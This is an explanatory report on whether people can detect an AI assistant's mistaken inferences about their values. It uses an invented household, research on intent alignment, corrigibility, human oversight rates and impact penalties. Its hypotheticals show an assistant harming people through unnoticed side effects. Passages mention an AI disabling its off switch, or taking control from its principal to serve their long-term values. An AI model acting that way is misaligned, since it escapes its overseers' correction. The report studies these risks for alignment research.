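# Value-inference errors that a less capable human principal cannot detect

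## Background: assistants that try to do what a person wants and can be mistaken

An AI assistant has to work out what a person wants before it can help, and most requests leave much of that unstated. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space. The user does not mean current projects or files that have no backup, but would probably not think to say so. The assistant has to infer this from the instruction, the user's past behaviour and any feedback it has received. This process is called value inference, and a value-inference error is a wrong conclusion about what the person wants.

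The person an assistant works for is called the *principal*, an economics term for someone who hands a task to an agent and then depends on the agent's judgement. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies the economic model to AI and traces misalignment to a mis-specified objective in the AI system or to unequal information between the principal and the AI. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith use "principals" for the people whose instructions a model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They distinguish principals from third parties, whose interests count but who give no orders. Principals are also responsible for correcting the AI when it goes wrong, and how well they can do this matters a great deal.

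### Trying to do what someone wants

In April 2018 Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment: an AI, A, is aligned with a human operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called this property *intent alignment*.

The definition concerns the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano compared the AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what H wants, and he listed mistakes that such an assistant could still make. It could misunderstand an instruction or misjudge what H wants on some occasion. It could miss a bad side effect of an action because it lacks some fact about the world, or foresee the side effect but fail to see that it is bad because it does not know enough about H's preferences. It could even build a second, unaligned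 AI while trying to build an aligned one. On his account, none of these mistakes counts against the assistant's alignment, and learning more about H would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

Christiano called the definition extremely imprecise. Nobody knows quite what it means for a machine-learning system to have an intention. He thought it was a mistake to infer the intention from the training objective, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans mostly do not aim for it. He thought the phrase "what H wants" was even less precise.

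The phrase "trying to do what H wants" is ambiguous. Suppose an assistant, A, goes to the shop to buy apples for a person, H, because it believes H likes them, when in fact H prefers oranges. On the *de re* reading ("about the thing"), "what H wants" refers to the particular thing H wants, which is oranges, so A is not trying to do what H wants. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), A is trying to do what H wants, because it aims to get whatever fits that description and is buying apples only because it believes they fit. Christiano chose the de dicto reading for intent alignment. An assistant can therefore remain intent-aligned through any number of value-inference errors, as long as it makes them while trying to serve its principal.

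Christiano expected an aligned assistant to decide whether to ask H by weighing how much the choice between apples and oranges matters to H, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. It can get this decision wrong too, and stay silent when it should have asked.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, questioned the word "want" in Christiano's definition. He raised the case of a person who misunderstands their own values and so asks for something harmful. An assistant that obliges seemed to count as aligned under Christiano's definition, but not under the usage of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, which had reserved "aligned" for systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. Christiano replied that he had always meant "want" in an idealised sense that is hard to define, and that adding "truly" was only for emphasis. He argued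 that ordinary English already idealises a little, since we say a helper made a mistake if they fail to mention a consideration that would have completely changed our view of what we wanted.

Dai doubted that readers would understand "want" and "values" in the idealised sense. In everyday speech, both words refer to what someone currently thinks they want. Christiano's talk of values that evolve over time encouraged that reading, since it makes little sense to want one's true values to change. Dai said he had probably understood the idealised sense once himself and then forgotten it. He recommended adding adjectives. That seems right, and the useful one is *reflective*. A principal's reflective preferences are what the principal would want if they understood the relevant facts and had thought them through. They can differ from what the principal asks for and from what the principal is pleased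 to receive.

*Value alignment* is more demanding than intent alignment. An AI is value-aligned when its goals match what is in fact good, or what the principal would value after full reflection. An intent-aligned assistant may fall short of this through simple error, and Dai worried that classing such errors as problems of "competence" makes them look unimportant. Christiano partly agreed. He had written that the problems outside his definition were much less urgent, but he withdrew the remark because he thought a definition should not settle research priorities. Dai also asked how inaccurate an AI's picture of its user could be before we would stop saying that it was trying to do what the user wants. Christiano had no formal answer and doubted that anyone else had one. He argued that any usable standard has to allow some errors, since no AI will know every relevant fact about a person's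 preferences, and that nobody had yet given a convincing account of which errors to allow.

### The Brandts and their assistant

The Brandts are an invented family of five. Ruth is a nurse who works shifts. Tomas is a self-employed kitchen fitter whose income is good in spring and low in winter. Their daughter Lena is fifteen and their son Jonas is nine. Ruth's father Karl, who is seventy-nine, lives in the downstairs back room and is alone in the house most weekdays.

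The house dates from 1931. Karl and his late wife bought it in 1974, and Ruth and Tomas later bought it from him with a mortgage whose fixed rate runs out in four years. It has a slate roof, a cellar that lets in water in wet winters, and wiring of several ages. For twenty years a roofer called Hale, who lives two streets away, did most of the repairs and usually stopped for a coffee with Karl.

Last spring Ruth and Tomas handed their household's affairs to an AI assistant. It pays the bills from the joint account and moves money between savings and the children's education fund. It renews or switches the insurance on the house, its contents, the van and Tomas's income. It also finds and hires people to do repairs, and may spend up to £1,500 on a job without asking. Its standing instructions are to keep the bills down, keep the house sound, and not bother the couple with small things. On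 Sunday evenings it sends a one-page summary, which Ruth spends about ten minutes on. Either parent can reverse a decision, change the instructions or switch the assistant off. Neither knows much about insurance terms, electrics or damp.

Ruth and Tomas are the principals. Karl and the children give the assistant no instructions, but their interests matter. We assume the assistant is intent-aligned, meaning that it has no purposes of its own, does not lie, and is honestly trying to help even when something goes wrong in the household.

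### Wrong facts, slips and wrong beliefs about values

The assistant looks through the house papers and finds a 2016 invoice for new felt under the slates. It concludes that the roof will last for decades and puts off an inspection. But the builder took the money and never did the work. The assistant understood what the Brandts care about and acted sensibly on the evidence, but it had a false belief about the roof.

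The assistant makes a different kind of error, a slip in execution, if it knows that rebuilding the house would cost £460,000 and that the Brandts want full cover, but enters £46,000 on the renewal form.

Now suppose the assistant has its facts straight and fills in the form correctly. The insurer offers to cut the premium by £180 a year if the family raises its excess, the part of any claim that the family pays, from £250 to £2,500. The assistant correctly puts the chance of a claim at 5% a year. The expected extra cost is then 0.05 × £2,250, or £112.50 a year, which leaves the family £67.50 a year better off on average. Ruth and Tomas said to keep the bills down, so the assistant accepts. But they would gladly pay £180 a year to avoid a £2,500 bill in February, when Tomas has little work. The assistant has made a value-inference error because it misjudged how they feel about risk.

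"Keep the bills down" gave the assistant some guidance, but people have several kinds of wants, and an instruction rarely covers them all. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish what a principal is asking for right now from the final goal behind the request, and both of these from "background desiderata", implicit standards that the principal might not mention even if asked about their goals. They also include the principal's right to make decisions about their own life, and the principal's long-term wellbeing. The Brandts' dread of a large winter bill is one of the background standards, and perhaps their wish to keep using Hale is another.

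In practice the three kinds of error overlap. Suppose an assistant has a pear tree in Karl's garden felled because its roots have begun to crack a drain, not knowing that Karl and his wife planted the tree the year they moved in. The assistant is surely both missing a fact about the tree and wrong about what the family values. If it had known the fact, it would probably have guessed the value, but an assistant that sees only a tree and a drain has no reason to look for the fact. Christiano's list puts the two errors side by side for a similar reason, since a side effect can go wrong either because nobody foresaw it or because somebody foresaw it and thought it harmless.

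A bad result also doesn't prove that there was an error. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes two uses of "misalignment", one for departure from an intended target and one for harmful outcomes, and argues that nobody can infer misalignment from outcomes alone. The target has to be set beforehand, because otherwise it is too easy to reconstruct one from whatever happened. If the Brandts would have taken the higher excess when properly informed, and a pipe then burst in the first month, the assistant understood them and they were unlucky.

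Tests of current AI agents only roughly separate value-inference errors from other failures. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on travel-planning tasks and scored invented facts, unworkable schedules and neglect of the traveller's unstated needs separately. The best agent, GPT-5.6, invented nothing on 94.9% of tasks and produced a physically workable plan on 86.3%, but it failed to fully meet travellers' unstated needs on 53.7% of the tasks that had them. The weaker agents failed in many ways at once, while GPT-5.6's remaining failures were mostly of this last kind. The comparison is suggestive, but 53.7% is not an exact measure of value-inference errors, because the scoring rule checks whether the bookings have facilities from a fixed list for each type of traveller, such as families with children. An agent that understood the need but booked the wrong hotel gets the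 same mark as one that never considered it. A fixed list also cannot capture what a particular family would want.

In *Implicit Intelligence*, which covers phone and computer tasks such as the request to delete old files, the best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, so the failure rate in everyday use is presumably lower. The results of *π-Bench* (2026), which tests personal assistants over long stretches of work, are closer to the Brandts' situation. Agents often gave a plausible answer to the explicit request but left hidden preferences unmet until the user stated them. But the user in *π-Bench* knew what was missing and could supply it.

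### Corrigibility and the appeal to correction

An assistant that takes correction well is *corrigible*. Early research used the term in a fairly narrow sense. In a report introduced by MIRI's *New paper* (2014), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong applied it to any AI system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. The researchers had in mind shutdown and changes to the system's preferences, both of which a rational agent has default incentives to resist.

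Christiano broadened the idea in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. He wanted AI systems that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI and correct any mistakes, keep him informed and spare him unpleasant surprises, help him clarify his own preferences, and leave him in effective control of his resources. This broad sense of corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and to help the principal find and fix mistakes, is the relevant one for value-inference errors. The Brandts' assistant is corrigible in the narrow sense if it restores the old insurance policy when Ruth tells it to. To be corrigible in the broad sense, it must also include the new excess in the Sunday summary, in words she can follow.

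Christiano imagined an AI that effectively pursues his long-term values and, to serve them, takes control away from him in the short term. He would call it aligned but not corrigible.

Christiano once believed that an AI would need to understand exactly what humans want over the very long term. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had moved to a more commonsense view, that it could be enough for a system to respect people's short-term preferences reasonably well. *Corrigibility* gives a reason: even an AI with a rough model of someone can predict that a person who presses the off button wants the machine to stop, and that they would object to being lied to. Christiano also held that corrigibility is a broad basin of attraction, within which roughly corrigible systems tend to become more corrigible. Askell and Carlsmith also rely on correction, arguing that current models may have mistaken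 beliefs or flawed values that humans need to be able to find and fix.

This report examines the claim that an intent-aligned assistant's errors of value inference are tolerable because the principal can correct them. The reason to doubt it is that people correct only the errors they notice. Ruth can undo the higher excess on any Sunday, but only if she realises there is something to undo.

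## What it takes for a person to detect an error

Suppose the line in the Brandts' Sunday summary reads "House insurance renewed, excess now £2,500, saving £180 a year". The assistant has left nothing out, but to see the mistake Ruth has to know what an excess is, remember that the old one was £250, and think of Tomas's winters. She has about ten minutes for the whole page. An insurance broker, or a friend who had once paid a large excess after a burst pipe, would probably question that line.

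A *detectable error* is therefore one that a particular principal, with a given time limit, checking budget and set of aids, would notice early enough to correct. The time limit is the last moment at which a correction would still help. For the excess, that is the day before an event the family has to claim for. The checking budget is the attention and money the principal can spend on checking. Aids include last year's policy, a comparison website or a second AI. People are not equally observant every day, so detectability is strictly a probability, and "undetectable" means that the probability is too low to rely on.

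Experiments show that detection depends on both the person and the error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short Python functions with a coding agent. On a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Beginners fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Fix rates differed even more between defects, with participants fixing one 8% of the time and another 75%.

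Detection also depends on how much checking is allowed and how it is done. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) allowed an AI reviewer of financial briefs one lookup in the companies' accounts, and the reviewer caught a third of the planted errors. *VADE* (2026) used 133 defects in financial and legal analyses that had been discovered because an independent attempt at the same work gave a different answer. An inspector who read only the original analysis and its evidence found 57% of them and missed 32% entirely. Many of the missed analyses were internally consistent, so nothing in them looked wrong. The insurance renewal is similar, since saving £180 is a good reason. To find the error reliably, Ruth would have to work out for herself what cover she would choose, which she hired the assistant to avoid doing.

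Aids do not always make people more accurate at detecting errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### The stages of correction

Noticing an error takes several steps, and a principal can fail at any of them. The table gives an invented probability of success at each step, assuming the principal succeeded at all the earlier ones.

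| Stage | What the principal has to do | Probability | Errors that tend to escape here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observing | See some consequence of the decision | 0.8 | Side effects on things nobody monitors |
| Judging | Recognise the consequence as bad | 0.6 | Results only an expert could judge; acceptable results when a better option existed |
| Tracing | Connect it with the assistant's decision | 0.7 | Small errors that add up over many decisions |
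| Timing | Do all this while a correction would still help | 0.9 | Harms that appear long after the decision |

The principal corrects 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.30 of the errors, so about 70% remain uncorrected even though each stage succeeds more often than not. A fuller Sunday summary that made observation perfect would raise the share corrected only to 0.38. Perfect judgement would raise it to 0.50, and as long as judgement stays at 0.6, improving the other stages cannot raise the share above 0.6. A widening capability gap could lower several of these probabilities at once, while an assistant that openly reports its doubts might raise some of them. A principal who fails at observing or judging also stays satisfied, so the assistant gets no sign that anything went wrong.

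For the multiplication to work, each probability has to be conditional on success at the earlier stages. Suppose half of all errors are obvious and pass both of two stages, while the other half are subtle and pass neither. Each stage then has an overall success rate of 0.5. Multiplying those rates gives a quarter, but the principal corrects half the errors. An average would also conceal that the principal corrects none of the subtle ones.

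Dissanayake and colleagues followed their participants through a similar sequence. In 65 of 71 cases with a silent defect, the participant checked something beyond the required tests. In 40 the check addressed a real risk in the task, in 35 it produced evidence that exposed the defect, and in 30 the participant understood that evidence. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of those 30 cases and in two others by different routes, which makes 28 of the 71 cases (39%). The largest drop, from 65 to 40, came from participants choosing the wrong thing to check. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would expose this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix the defect, they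 rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Tracing the cause was easy for these programmers because they knew who had written the code and could see all of it. It is harder in a house. If a damp patch appears in Jonas's bedroom in November, the cause might be the roof inspection that the assistant put off, a cheap gutter repair it ordered in June, or a wet autumn. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents that work through many steps, uses the term "observability debt" for cases where diagnosis depends on missing information about which step relied on which. It suggests measuring how long detection takes and how often people blame the wrong cause.

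Whether a principal catches an error in time depends partly on when they look. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because wrong actions can be irreversible and reviewing outputs does not reliably catch them. The Brandts asked for a weekly page because they did not want to supervise the work as it happened.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight in much the same way. Signs of trouble have to be available, the overseer has to detect and interpret them and then be able to act, and a workable intervention has to exist.

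### Hits, false alarms and rare errors

Ruth could catch every error by objecting to every decision. A measure of detection therefore has to count needless objections as well, and signal detection theory does this. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people overseeing AI. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of bad decisions that the checker flags. The *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of good decisions that the checker flags. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the two standard quantities that follow from them:

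d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Sensitivity, d′, measures how different good and bad decisions look to the checker. The criterion, c, is higher when the checker wants more evidence before flagging a decision.

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 decisions in half a year, counting every bill, transfer and booking, and 2% of them contain an error. Ruth flags 60% of the bad decisions (12 of 20) and 5% of the good ones (49 of 980), which gives a d′ of about 1.9. Only 12 of her 61 flags, or about one in five, are correct. Her judgement is fairly good, but there are so many more good decisions than bad ones that even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits.

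If following up each flag takes ten minutes of reading and asking, 61 flags take more than ten hours. Ruth's Sunday sessions over the same half-year total 4 hours 20 minutes. Even if she spent all of that time on follow-up, she would get through 26 flags and find about five of the 20 errors.

Ruth could also flag decisions more selectively. With the same sensitivity, cutting her false-alarm rate to 1% would cut her hit rate to about 33%. She would then raise about 17 flags, of which two in five would be right, but she would miss 13 errors instead of 8. This may well be the sensible choice. When good decisions outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, and a miss does no more harm than a false alarm, a checker should flag a decision only if what she sees in it is at least 49 times as likely to appear in a bad decision as in a good one. Some misses harm the Brandts far more than losing ten minutes would,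 but Ruth cannot tell in advance which ones.

People become worse at finding things that seldom appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners. Early work attributed it to searchers becoming more willing to answer "nothing there". *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that searchers also stop paying attention. Adding more people may not help much, because in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), groups of people labelling images showed the same bias as individuals. Tomas, reading the summary after Ruth, would have the same reasons to skim it.

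Something similar seems to happen when people approve an AI agent's actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this alone does not prove carelessness. But according to the software blog Hyrax, testers in Anthropic's comparison stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, and their success rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently examine some things closely.

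A visible failure can make people more alert to errors, though perhaps not for long. In the coding experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that immediately followed an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people.

A second AI could do the checking without getting bored, but it would still produce false alarms. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific code. They caught between 31 and 46 of 47 planted defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of 69 clean changes. The model that caught the most defects also wrongly rejected the most clean changes. If 2% of changes were defective, only about one in thirty of that model's rejections would be correct. Most of its objections to clean changes identified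 real weaknesses, so some of the others could still be useful, but somebody would have to read them. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that AI overseers caught nearly every planted error when the evidence against it was clearly visible. But one overseer's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accompanying account of the work grew more detailed.

### Deception, neglect, disagreement and lateness

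An error can be undetectable without any deception. The assistant would be deceiving Ruth if it left the new excess out of the summary to avoid an argument, but it could also report the excess honestly and she might still not see why it matters. The difference affects the remedy, because an honest assistant will answer truthfully when Ruth asks whether anything it has done could leave them with a large bill.

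People also notice errors and let them go. Tomas might see that the assistant has stopped using Hale for the gutters, mind a little, and do nothing. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students delegated everyday tasks to an agent. They often put up with imperfect output, but not with unauthorised actions that were irreversible or visible to others. Tomas's choice may be reasonable, and he still had the chance to correct the assistant.

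Sometimes there is no error to detect. Suppose Tomas's accountant looks at the bills and says that the family wastes money by heating Karl's room all day. Ruth and Tomas know what it costs, have thought about it, and want the room warm. The accountant has different values, but a value-inference error is judged against the Brandts' own reflective preferences. This standard can be awkward to apply because people's idea of a correct result may change while they are checking, so a principal who objects may have found a mistake or changed their mind.

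In the pear tree case, Karl sees the stump within the hour and knows at once what he has lost and who ordered the felling. He can make sure that the assistant asks next time, but he cannot get the tree back. Although Karl noticed the error quickly, it was not detectable by the definition above, because nobody could have noticed it in time to save the tree.

### How researchers study errors that nobody noticed

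To count the errors a person missed, somebody has to know more than that person did. One way is to plant the errors, as in the coding experiment, so that researchers know exactly how many there are to find. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 professionals in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an earlier study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

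The weakness of planting errors is that experimenters can plant only those they think of. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Nobody knows how closely the mix of planted errors resembles the mix in real papers. Planted errors are also usually far more common than real ones, and participants may come to expect them. In the coding experiment, the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% to 51% after participants saw their first results, and one participant said they had begun to suspect a trap. Such suspicion raises scores in studies that count the errors participants catch but not their false alarms.

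Value-inference errors are especially hard to plant in experiments. An experimenter can plant a bug by breaking a written specification, but nobody has written down how the Brandts feel about a large bill in February. The experimenter would have to find out what each participant wants before deliberately getting it wrong, so most of these experiments provide more evidence about factual errors and slips than about value-inference errors.

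Another study design has better judges review the cases afterwards. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), used this design. Medical reviewers identified cases in which patients came to harm, and the office asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of 266 events were missing, and in 46% of the missing cases staff had not considered the event to be harm. In those cases, trained staff failed at the judging stage, or at least used a narrower definition of harm than the reviewers did. Later review depends on the reviewers' standards and on what the records contain. A surveyor could tell the Brandts that their roof is failing, but only the Brandts, once they have the facts, can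 decide how much they would pay to avoid a winter bill.

The last design is to wait for the consequences. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve people before their experiment, and several said that it took a visible failure, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist, for them to realise they were not checking. People cannot detect an error this way if it never causes a visible failure. With a 5% chance of a claim each year, the Brandts have about a 60% chance of going ten years without one (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If they then remember the higher excess at all, they will remember it as a saving. In hindsight, people can also mistake bad luck for an error.

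Asking users takes less work than any of these methods, but it undercounts errors. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many said they check what AI gives them. But the coding experiment showed that people can check and still miss errors, and they cannot report an error they never noticed. They also forget some of the errors they did notice. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found in *Babysitting AI Agents* that the failures people recall unprompted do not track the ones they have experienced. If Ruth and Tomas can name three mistakes from the past year but notice only 30% of the assistant's mistakes, it made about ten.

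## Side effects on things nobody thought to monitor

Ruth and Tomas check the bills, the bank balance and the repairs, so that is where they find mistakes, but the assistant's actions also change things that nobody checks. A *side effect* is a change that an action causes but that the task neither asks for nor needs. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that crosses a room and breaks a vase it could have walked around. Breaking eggs to make an omelette can't be undone either, but it isn't a side effect, because the task requires it.

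In June the assistant stops hiring Hale because a firm in the next town charges less. It knows from old messages that Hale usually had coffee with Karl, but it assumes that this has no bearing on whom to hire. This assumption is a value-inference error, because Hale was one of Karl's few weekday visitors, and Ruth and Tomas would gladly have paid the difference if they had thought about it. The new roofers do good work and leave. Tomas sees a different van outside and doesn't give it any more thought. Karl doesn't know that anyone made a decision and supposes that Hale is busy. The Sunday summary correctly reports a lower bill and a dry roof.

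The Brandts never told the assistant to protect Karl's company because they had never needed to. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that a full instruction would have to cover both the task and the much larger set of things not to do. People forget these other preferences because the world already satisfies them. Contracts have the same gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) opens with a remark by the contract law scholar Ian Macneil that two people can never communicate completely, so promises can never be a complete basis for dealing with the future.

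### What happens to the things an instruction omits

Leaving something out of an instruction would do little harm if the assistant left unmentioned things alone. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a four-part model to show when the assistant will change them instead.

1. The state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute the person cares about, with higher numbers better. A utility function U gives the value of each state to the person. It is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute.
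2. The attributes share limited resources. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute i also has a floor, bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.
3. The person gives the robot a *proxy*, a continuous, strictly increasing function of only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.
4. The robot changes the world gradually, through feasible states, and brings the proxy as close as possible to its highest feasible value. The person can predict nothing else about its behaviour.

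If this process settles, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible values might be quite acceptable.

The main theorem gives a condition under which optimising a proxy can cause an arbitrarily large loss of utility. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person is compact. Since U and C are continuous, this means the set is bounded, so pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute k, there is a threshold B such that optimising the proxy brings true utility down to u or lower whenever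 the floor bₖ is below B. (If the proxy's value never settles, utility may recover temporarily, but it keeps falling back to that level.)

The Brandts' case can be put in numbers. Let b stand for low bills, h for a sound house and k for Karl's company, and suppose that

U = −16 × (2⁻ᵇ + 2⁻ʰ + 2⁻ᵏ), with b + h + k ≤ 6.

Each extra point on an attribute is worth half as much as the one before. The limit of 6 represents the money and tradespeople's time that all three attributes draw on. Scores can be negative, and the lowest possible score for Karl's company is −4. The instructions mention only bills and the house, so the proxy is −16 × (2⁻ᵇ + 2⁻ʰ).

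| Stage | Low bills | Sound house | Karl's company | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assistant | 1 | 1 | 4 | −16 | −17 |
| Slightly cheaper, quicker repairs | 2 | 2 | 2 | −8 | −12 |
| Hale no longer comes | 3 | 3 | 0 | −4 | −20 |
| No taxi to Karl's lunch club | 4 | 4 | −2 | −2 | −66 |
| No landline in Karl's room | 5 | 5 | −4 | −1 | −257 |

The proxy improves at every stage. True utility improves at first and then collapses, and the last stage raises the proxy by one point while lowering the family's true utility by 191. If a floor kept Karl's company from falling below 2, the process would stop at the second row, which is the best state available.

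The instruction was also sensible when the Brandts gave it. In the first row, another point on bills or the house is worth about eight times as much as another point of Karl's company. The assistant reversed this by following the instruction, which was out of date by the third row, where another point of Karl's company is worth eight times as much as another point on either of the others.

The boundedness condition matters too. If every point were worth the same as the last, so that U was b + h + k, the assistant could trade Karl's company for savings forever without making the family worse off overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a sufficient condition for boundedness that rules this out. U and C must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and raising an attribute must always use up at least some minimum amount of the shared resource. The utility gained per unit of resource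 must also never rise as an attribute grows, and must shrink towards zero. Diminishing returns of this kind are common. In their example, a website ranks content and its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of the four went into the proxy, true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) and published its reviews. One reviewer complained that the result depended heavily on the assumption of strictly increasing functions, and that the main theorem came close to restating its own condition. That seems fair, though writing the condition down is still useful. The theorem also describes where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins. An assistant that made a few savings and stopped would have done the Brandts some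 good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied an interactive version, in which the person looks at the world at regular intervals and then either switches the robot off or gives it a new proxy. If the robot may waste resources freely, the safest policy is to switch it off at once. If it wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough between inspections, the person can guarantee improvement by always naming the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource. But the person in this model sees the whole state of the world and knows which attributes matter most. Another of the NeurIPS reviewers objected that people often don't know this, and that this is a large part of why objectives are hard to specify. Ruth would have to add Karl's company to the instructions at the second row of the table, when everything she monitors is improving.

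### Penalties for impact

Holding every omitted attribute constant would solve the problem in the model, since any gain on the proxy would then be a real gain. But it could also be harmful, and the same reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height the objective does not mention. A robot required to keep the height constant would have to keep cutting the tree. The robot would also need a list of the omitted attributes, which nobody has.

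Impact penalties are meant to limit side effects without requiring a list of what to monitor. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d(s; s′), where s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β weights the penalty. An agent making an omelette should then walk around a vase in its path, because the detour loses little reward, but still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty.

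*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, counts the futures that an action closes off. Let R(x; z) be close to 1 if the agent can get from state x to state z quickly, and 0 if it cannot get there at all. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states z:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0),

where |S| is the number of possible states. Felling Karl's pear tree would incur a large penalty, because no future with that tree in it can be reached any more.

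The baseline for measuring side effects has to be chosen carefully. If it is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, including changes that other people want. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If the baseline is the state that would have arisen had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems, but it fails for a car on a winding road. Doing nothing for a moment would crash the car and spill any coffee in it, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling the coffee.

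The penalty would also do little to protect Karl's mornings with Hale. The assistant can ring Hale again at any time, so hardly any state becomes unreachable. The lost mornings can't be recovered, but they add to the penalty only if the assistant's model of the world includes a record of them.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which looks at goals instead of states. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward that the agent could still collect for that goal after taking action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

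R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where R is the reward for the task and λ sets the degree of caution. An action is costly if it greatly changes what the agent could achieve for other goals, in either direction. Counting increases as well as decreases discourages the agent from disabling its own off switch, which would raise its prospects for nearly every goal.

Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals could be random. Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, with hazards such as a crate that could get stuck in a corner and a person the agent could bump into. With 30 random goals, the full method had the best outcome in all five worlds, and as few as five goals were enough to discourage side effects. A simpler version failed on the off switch because it looked only one step ahead. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next,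 so disabling it now appears to change very little. In the paper's worked example, at the settings used in the experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas a comparison with actually being shut down would make it 250. The full method simulates several steps ahead, which helps only with effects that appear within those steps.

### Whether "impact" depends on knowing what matters

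Wei Dai raised a more basic objection in the discussion of Christiano's definition. Responding to the suggestion that an AI could avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understood people's values, Dai asked how it could tell which actions were high-impact before it had a utility function. No action can be undone in every detail, so calling one reversible means that its effect on what matters can be undone. A new pear tree in the same hole restores the garden for someone who wants pears, but not for Karl. Dai concluded that the suggestion would work only for an AI that was already fairly sure of people's values.

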